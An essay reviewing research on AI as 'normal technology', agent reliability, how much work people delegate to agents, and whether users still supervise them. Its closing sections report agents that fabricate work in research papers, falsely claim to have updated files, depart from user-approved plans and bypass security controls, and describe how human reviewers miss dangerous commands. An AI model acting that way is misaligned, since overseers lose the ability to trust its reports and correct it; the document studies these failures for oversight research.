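In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology, a term they also applied to technologies as significant as electricity and the internet. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, and predicted that its largest economic and social effects would take decades. In a companion piece later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they did not expect capabilities to stall, but thought even rapid progress would have slow effects.

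Their talk of transformative AI and rapid progress in 2026 is therefore mostly a change of emphasis. Their views have changed more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they gave it little space, reasoning that a better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the technology. They did concede in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In 2026 it is the first item on their research agenda. They also now call for "dramatic institutional change", and the four theses that define their position no longer mention decades.

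Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people, including many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They also disagree with those who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Clinical trials, for example, will delay new medicines however quickly AI finds promising drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but think the next question is how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it in computer simulations.

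### From a capable model to a filed tax return

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, lists the steps as invention, product development, adoption, and changes to organizations, laws and norms. Suppose a new model fills in tax forms correctly in a laboratory test, and an accounting firm wants to use it. The times below are invented, and some steps could overlap.

| Step | What has to happen | Possible time |
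|---|---|---|
| Product | A developer connects the model to bank records, payroll data and filing software | 6 to 12 months |
| Reliability | The firm tries the agent on real returns, with one main filing season a year | 1 to 3 years |
| Adoption | Staff learn which returns to hand over, and clients agree to share their records | 1 to 3 years |
| Redesign of work | The firm changes who collects documents, who checks returns and what it charges | 1 to 2 years |
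| Law and oversight | Lawmakers decide who signs and who pays for mistakes, and the tax authority learns to spot one error repeated across thousands of returns | 2 to 10 years |

A better model might shorten the first two steps, but it can't bring forward the next filing season or a vote in the legislature, and the tax authority may take years to question a faulty return.

Redesigning work matters because preparing the form is only part of the job. If a tax return takes four hours, the firm might spend one getting documents from the client, two preparing the form and one checking and signing it. An agent that prepared forms instantly would save two hours, so the same staff could handle at most twice as many returns. To do better, the firm would have to get documents straight from banks, or check only unusual returns, which the law might not allow. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often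 speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottlenecks remain.

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Economic historians often attribute this delay to factory design. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Some institutions take even longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the disadvantages of keeping it are obvious.

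### Results that are easy to check

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A task is easy to verify if someone can check the result quickly, however hard it was to produce. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Open-ended tasks have no such check. A program can confirm that a tax return adds up, but nobody can quickly tell whether an adviser was right to recommend that a couple turn their business into a company.

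They base this partly on an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The experimenters gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 worth of model use and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

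The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented servers that kept crashing. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' research judgment was much worse. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on one method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers found basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

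Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest, and Kapoor and Narayanan were testing a claim they had reason to want confirmed. But other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each on questions from US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

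It is less clear that the gap is growing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, though the models mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Agents also cannot do all the work that is easier to check. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

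The effect on society also depends on how much valuable work is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know even for AI research. Much of a tax preparer's work is easy to check, so agents could take over a large part of it while still giving poor advice about whether to form a company.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose two agents each get 900 of 1,000 tax returns right. The first agent's mistakes are the 100 returns with foreign income, so a firm can give those to a person and file the rest. The second agent is equally likely to fail on any return, so the firm has to check all 1,000 to find the 100 mistakes.

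*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. The first agent's p is always 1 or 0, so it scores a perfect 1. The second agent's p is 0.9 on every return, so it scores 0.64. The paper also measures whether agents cope with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, whether their stated confidence predicts success, and how much harm their failures do.

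The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had done correctly on another run, and rewording a request could make some of them fail. Newer models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. However, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use agents for financial tasks. These results come from only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks.

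A firm can make an agent's answers somewhat more reliable by running it several times and taking the majority answer. If the second agent's errors were independent, the majority answer from five runs would be right 99% of the time. This works for a single figure such as the tax owed, but five different business plans have no majority answer. Even for tax, runs of the same model may make the same error.

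Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. This may be why people adopt agents quickly for work they check themselves and more slowly for work they would like to stop checking.

### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms. They criticize bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. In the tax example, one reform might let banks send records straight to the tax authority, and another might settle in advance who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

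Kapoor and colleagues also want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it even if they didn't predict it. A resilient tax authority might hold suspicious refunds for a few days, correct thousands of identical errors at once, and keep enough trained staff to process returns if a widely used agent failed. They consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience also fits their view that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects.

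The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Nonproliferation also makes safety depend on one barrier, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. They accept some restrictions, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They are most critical of measures that act on predicted harms, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass the normal lawmaking process.

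### Whether the delays will last

A software company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, without the power stations, cables and new factories that electricity needed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product update overcame what had looked like a slow human habit. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code have also spread quickly, although programmers can test code immediately and seldom need a new law before using it.

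Agents may also make adopting agents cheaper. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. Agents that can repair crashing servers on their own might soon do much of this work, such as connecting an accounting firm's systems and moving its old records. New firms could also design their work around agents from the start and take clients from firms that adapt slowly. These changes could greatly shorten the technical steps, but neither an agent nor a new firm can decide who is legally responsible for an incorrect tax return.

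A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that a fairly general personal assistant working out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation of the theory. OpenAI's Dots are meant to be such an assistant, but they would count against the theory only if they work reliably for ordinary users. A broader test would compare how fast agents spread in places with the same models but different rules. If tax agents spread as fast in countries with strict rules for tax preparers as in countries with lenient ones, law would matter less than the theory implies.

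### If the harm comes first

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start would look the same whether or not a sudden change came later. Gradual change can also be harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence step by step, and in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues the damage takes generations to appear. Slow adoption would give people more time to prevent these losses, but it would not make them less likely if nobody acted.

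Some harms from AI don't depend on organizations adopting it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this is true of harms caused by attackers, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Ordinary users can also cause trouble, for example by having agents write so many complaints that a court faces a backlog before it has adopted any AI itself.

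A policy of resilience has a serious problem, because it relies on the same institutions that the theory expects to change slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is sclerotic, and warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, they may have to use harsher and less effective measures later. If criminals can use agents to file false refund claims this season but the tax authority needs three years to buy software that detects them, slow adoption by honest accounting firms won't protect the tax authority.

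## How much work people have handed to agents

Each of these views depends on how much people delegate, and on which tasks. For example, agents erode shared knowledge only if people hand over the problems they used to learn from, and a customer gains a cheap representative only by letting an agent act for them. The total amount of delegation is therefore of little use by itself for testing these views. If agents wrote code for every programmer but did nothing else, most of the predictions would remain untested.

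### How many people use agents

In March 2026, Ipsos polled 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI (Ipsos, 2026). Ipsos recruits this panel from a random sample of addresses, so the answers should be fairly representative. According to NBC News, 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week, while 49% had used AI to search the web. Epoch AI reports that only half of adults had used AI that week, so the share of all adults who had used an agent was probably about one in 25. A policy researcher quoted by NBC put it at one in 12 Americans, which treats the 8% as a share of all adults.

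Use of AI in general is much higher than use of agents, and people easily confuse the two. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information. In August, according to Gallup (2026), 16% of US employees used AI at work every day and 53% used it at least a few times a year.

Even these broad figures depend on who answers the question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% said they used generative AI for work. A manager answering for a whole firm may not know that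 staff use a chatbot to draft emails.

### One agent in three settings

Companies' own records give much more detail than polls. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The paper compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts provided by an employer or other organization, and OpenAI staff. The figures below are for periods ending around June 11, 2026.

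| | Personal accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex in 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved procedure that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

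Codex grew fivefold but still had under 1% of personal users, because it started small and ChatGPT has a very large number of users. That figure also leaves out some delegation, because ChatGPT can use tools too. It did so in 22% of its turns in one week of June, while 40% of Codex turns used none. Someone whose chatbot searches ten shops and compares prices has used something close to an agent, but may not think of it as one when answering a poll.

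People in all three groups can use the same agent, so the large differences between them must come from something else. Johnston and colleagues point to access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. This is good evidence that organizations determine how quickly work is handed to agents. But OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, because they know the models unusually well, can use them without limit, and often work on the systems themselves.

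The same records show how fast an organization can change. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex produced almost none of the AI-generated text in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20%, and within another month about 75%. The company was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time. OpenAI moved office work to agents within months, but it was a willing employer and didn't have to wait for a new law or persuade a cautious supplier.

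### Why the amount of text does not measure value

The second row of the table counts output tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes. This total mostly reflects the heaviest users. Among engineers at organizations that used OpenAI's products, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but its share of each engineer's tokens averaged only 26.8%. Suppose nine out of ten engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth generates 91,000 with Codex. Codex then accounts for 91% of the group's tokens, but its share per engineer averages only 10%. Among legal staff at these organizations, Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens, and its share per person averaged 1.9%.

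Token counts also don't measure the value of the work. An agent that fails four times before it succeeds generates more text than one that succeeds on the first try. A message accepting a $20,000 settlement may take a dozen tokens but matter more than thousands of lines of test code. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly token output of the median OpenAI researcher grew more than 50-fold, and that of the median employee in a legal role grew 13-fold. This doesn't show that the researchers achieved 50 times as much. Part of the growth came from people switching from chatbots to agents, which generate text for steps that a chatbot leaves to the user.

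### How large the tasks are

A better measure is how long an experienced person would need to do the work. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate this from the requests that people sent to Codex. In December 2025, 35.4% of users with personal accounts sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more, and by May 2026 the share was 70.2%. For requests that would take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

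These percentages are shares of users, so someone who sends 200 small requests and one large one in a month counts the same as someone who sends only large ones. The estimates measure what people asked for, whether or not Codex managed to do it. They come from 0.1% of personal accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train models on their data. Still, a twelvefold rise in five months is too large to dismiss as noise and suggests that many users now at least try to hand over a full day's work.

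Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides an earlier baseline for how long agents work at a time. It measured turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in early autumn to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter.

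The growth was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were gradually learning to trust the agent, and that its models could already handle more than people gave them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But an agent may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, so METR's estimate and the length of an agent's turns don't measure the same thing. A faster model also makes turns shorter, even if people delegate just as much.

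On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it working for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, the typical user still ran Codex only now and then during the day.

People mostly decide what agents should do and let the agents decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions for each instruction. In the terms used earlier, these people gave Claude a lot of task autonomy and much less role autonomy.

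People who knew their subject handed over more work at a time. An expert's instruction set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Claude could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that people need some general knowledge to benefit from an agent's help. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because Claude judged both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

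### What people hand over

Programmers adopted agents first, and software is still the main use. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, almost half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates software's share, because a programming task can involve hundreds of small edits while a restaurant booking takes only a few steps.

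The work has since become more varied. In the later Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Data analysis and writing documents doubled from about 10% to 20%, and running existing software rose from 14% to 21%. The number of Codex users outside software also grew faster than the number of developers, and OpenAI's staff use it for planning, recruiting and sales. Anthropic compared the Claude Code sessions with freelance job advertisements and estimated that the work in an average session had become 27% more valuable, though this rough figure is better for following trends than for pricing the work.

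People use agents differently when the agent runs in a web browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, between July and October 2025. Personal matters made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional work 30% and education 16%. By subject, 36% of requests concerned productivity, such as editing documents or managing accounts, 21% learning and research, 16% media and 10% shopping.

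Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9% of requests. This matters for the view that agents deplete knowledge, because students learn by solving exercises. But the category doesn't separate students who wanted an explanation from those who wanted the answer. Perplexity had also opened Comet to university students in September, which probably raised the figure. The data give little support to the hopeful view, because Perplexity's list of tasks has no entry for negotiating a price or making a complaint, although some refund requests may count as managing orders.

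Comet's users were far from typical. People in richer and better-educated countries were more likely to use the agent. Digital technology workers made up 28% of those who used it, and together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship they made up over 70%. People who got the browser on its first day were twice as likely to try the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October, and sent it nine times as many requests. The first group had either paid for a $200-a-month subscription or come from a waiting list, so they were already keen. They also had 15 weeks to use the agent, compared with less than three for the October group.

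Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In the sample of customers' agents from early 2026, Claude classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a longer task is more likely to include one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many coding tasks would have none and an agent that answers customers would have several. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or part of a test.

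The best evidence on ordinary jobs comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. It covered ten common tasks, such as analyzing data and keeping records. One in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Some of these people may have used a chatbot rather than an agent, since the question covered AI of every kind. The result is still a closer measure of delegation than the share of people who use AI, because workers reported who does the work.

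AI seldom did a whole task. It did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of the people who design software or computer systems, and for less than 7% of the people doing any other task. Workers said they saved time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, and on 37% of those where it did part. In both groups, about one in six tasks took longer than before. Workers used 66% of the results with at most minor changes, but only 6% with no changes.

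Some of the work people give to AI is new. In Epoch AI's March survey, 27% of employed people who used AI for work said it had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said it had created new ones. Most people still work in broadly the same way. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, only 14% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

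### How much people could hand over

Current use would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how much work agents could do. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimate this for 146 countries. They had two Claude models rate 18,796 tasks from O*NET, a US government catalog of what people do in each occupation. The ratings had four levels:

- The agent has no meaningful role.
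- The agent assists while a person does the task.
- The agent does substantial parts alone, but a person must do or check at least one essential step.
- The agent does the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

When the two models disagreed, the researchers used the lower rating. They then weighted tasks by importance and frequency within each occupation, and occupations by number of workers. They conclude that 35.2% of task time in the world's jobs can be at least partly delegated (the third level or above) and 2.5% can be fully delegated.

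The 35.2% counts whole tasks. If preparing forms makes up half of a tax preparer's job and reaches the third level, the index counts that entire half, even though a person still has to check the forms. A separate estimate puts the share of time agents could take over at 29.5%. "Task time" is also a loose term, since importance multiplied by frequency doesn't measure hours.

The result depends heavily on the rater. Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone gives 35.3%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gives 51.4%. A group of people rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and their ratings exactly matched the models' joint rating on 71% of them. This supports the lower figure, although one of the paper's two authors led the group.

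Full delegation was most likely for tasks that models estimated would take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks tend to be part of a physical or personal activity, and long ones usually include at least one step that needs a person. This is compatible with a quarter of Codex users asking for eight hours of work or more, because those users can hand over a large task and still supply the missing judgment themselves. In a typical Codex exchange, the first request is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work, so people seem to start with the big job and then correct the details.

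Agents could do much more of the work in rich countries than in poor ones. Tasks that people could at least partly delegate make up 48.7% of work in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income countries, where more people farm, build or do other physical work. Managers have the highest share of partly delegable work, at 81.8%, but almost no work that agents could do completely. Clerical workers have the highest share of work that agents could do completely, because other people can state the goal of that work and accept the result.

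Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that use of Claude across 101 countries rose closely with the share of work that can be delegated (a correlation of 0.86). They had expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their mix of jobs would predict, but there was no such gap. Claude use and the share of delegable work both rise with income, so the correlation doesn't prove that the kind of work drives adoption. It does suggest that slow organizations are only part of the reason people in poorer countries use AI less.

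The index measures what is feasible, regardless of what employers or the law allow. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for signs that people had handed tasks to agents. They collected about 888,000 skill files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A skill file is a written procedure that an agent can follow whenever a certain task comes up. They measured how closely these files resembled the O*NET tasks of each occupation. Across occupations, this resemblance matched what AI is technically able to do more closely than it matched chatbot use. Writing a procedure takes effort, so people may bother only when they expect the agent to succeed.

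Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the better-paid ones had more matching files, but among those that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones had fewer. Perhaps expert work is hard to write down in advance, or perhaps professionals have enough independence to keep it for themselves. If the second explanation is right, professions such as law and medicine could slow the loss of expertise that Hartzog and Silbey fear. But the sample may be misleading, since judges and surgeons seldom publish files on GitHub, and a programmer can post a contract-review procedure that no lawyer uses.

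### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The tasks came from 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person answered for one scenario in each area. People would hand over the entire task in 15.0% of the answers, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest.

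People were most willing to delegate communication tasks, such as scheduling an appointment, where 25.3% of answers favored handing over everything. The figure was 21.1% for travel and 10.0% for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% wanted no AI involvement. People were divided on personal finance, with 17.0% of answers in favor of handing over everything and 18.7% in favor of handing over nothing.

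Many people described a middle course in their own words. One wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues stress this wish to keep the final decision, but people explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control in only 8.8% of the written answers. Others may have assumed they would have control, so the figure could understate how many want it.

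Participants who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, as did those who had already used AI for the same task. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Because 62% of the participants had a positive attitude towards AI and over half used language models daily, the public is probably more reluctant to delegate.

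Polls suggest that the general public is more cautious. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adults what they would let AI do without human oversight. Only 28% would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, and the same share would let it answer their calls and messages. More than half would definitely not let it represent them in a legal dispute. In another 2026 YouGov poll, 56% would not let an AI shop for them at all and a further 24% would insist on approving every transaction, which leaves at most a fifth who might let an agent buy things alone.

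People who use AI more are more willing to let it act for them. Among those who use it at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8% of those who never use it. Using AI may make people trust it, in which case much of today's reluctance will fade as use spreads. Or people who already trusted AI may have adopted it first, in which case everyone else will be harder to win over. A single poll can't distinguish these explanations, but a survey that followed the same people for a year or two could.

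### What the records leave out

The company records described here end by June 2026, before OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse arrived that autumn. The finding that under 1% of personal users had tried Codex may therefore badly understate how many people have an agent now. The number of purchases, disputes and messages that agents complete for a typical user each month would be a more useful measure than the number of accounts, because many people who open one may never give their agent anything important to do.

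Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) may help. It began in October 2026 with 2,015 US adults and will repeat its core questions every month. Several questions differ from those in the March and July surveys, so the new answers can't simply be treated as a continuation of the old ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity ran the usage studies on their own products. They have a commercial interest in showing that agents are useful and spreading fast, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. The companies also used their own models for much of the measuring, such as to guess users' occupations or how long a task would take. Each company has data only on its own product, so if a programmer moves from Codex to Claude Code, Anthropic records a new user even though no additional work has gone to agents.

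Changes in who uses an agent can also hide changes in how people use it. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Newcomers tend to give an agent less freedom, so the typical turn could stay at 45 seconds even while experienced users were handing over more work. When a few enthusiasts produce most of the text, the data can instead make it look as if people are handing over more work than most of them are.

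None of these studies measures the effects of delegation on a society. When a worker tells Epoch AI that AI now does a task that used to go to a coworker, the coworker may have lost hours, moved to better work or never liked the task. The reported time savings may also mislead, because people probably give whole tasks to AI when they expect it to do them well. An employer could learn more by giving agents to randomly chosen teams first and comparing how much finished work teams deliver with and without them, taking into account the time people spend checking and correcting the work.

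## Whether people still supervise the agents they use

The time people spend checking an agent's work matters beyond productivity, because the views described earlier make opposite assumptions about it. Those who hope agents will represent people cheaply assume that the customer sets the terms, judges the result and can stop an agent that goes wrong. Hartzog and Silbey, like Kulveit, fear that approval will become a formality.

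Most of the direct evidence comes from programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Before running a command that deletes a folder, for example, it would ask the user, who could approve, refuse or tell Claude to stop asking.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which those who approve every step rarely need to do.

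Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The share of turns that users interrupt also doesn't account for how much the agent does in each turn. Suppose the agent takes 5 actions per turn for a newcomer and 12 for an experienced user. If the newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the newcomer interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 133. So the experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but interrupts less often per action.

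Among agents that Anthropic's customers built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nobody can approve thousands of steps one by one, so on long tasks people depend more on the agent to stop and ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though that doesn't show it asked at the right moments.

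### What people miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for a single action and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the user checked it for danger either, since they may have wanted a different design.

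Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The study changed only the displayed text, so approving the request did no harm. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated check, in which an AI system reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

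The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

Human testers would have added very little to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Reviewers who saw only the few doubtful commands might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

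Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells Claude Code and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. The setting was also artificial. Testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The automated check was built to block destructive commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people miss danger than that the automated check works well.

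Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

### A new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

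Many users had already stopped reviewing permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude not to ask again about commands. The new default can add a check for these users, but it takes away a decision that people who read every request used to make.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. Anthropic's new default fits this argument, because it changed who reviews most actions without requiring a more capable agent. The default also makes later usage data harder to interpret, because new users now start without approving each step, whereas before August users had to choose to stop.

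### Giving up oversight or moving it

People may be abandoning oversight because the agent is usually right and checking is tedious. The testers became less vigilant, which supports this explanation. Or people may be shifting their attention from single steps to plans and finished work, as a manager does with a trusted employee. The many rejected plans and the rising rate of interruptions fit this second explanation better.

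To tell whether people are shifting their oversight from single steps to plans and finished work, or giving it up, researchers could plant errors in all three and follow the same users over hundreds of sessions. If people are shifting their oversight, they should catch fewer errors in single steps but at least as many in plans and finished work. If they are giving it up, they should catch fewer errors in all three. It would also help to know whether users tend to interrupt agents soon after harmful actions or at random. The study should cover more than programming, where results are unusually easy to check.

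Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which agents handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it gave a false account of its actions. One user learned that an agent had falsely reported updating one of 15 files. Someone who reads only the plan and the final summary would miss both kinds of failure.

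### Failures that are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of these failures. Users tended to think the more serious types were harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious and hardest to notice, and a flattering reply as less serious and easy to notice. If these ratings are right, a user could correct an agent many times a day and still miss the most serious failures.

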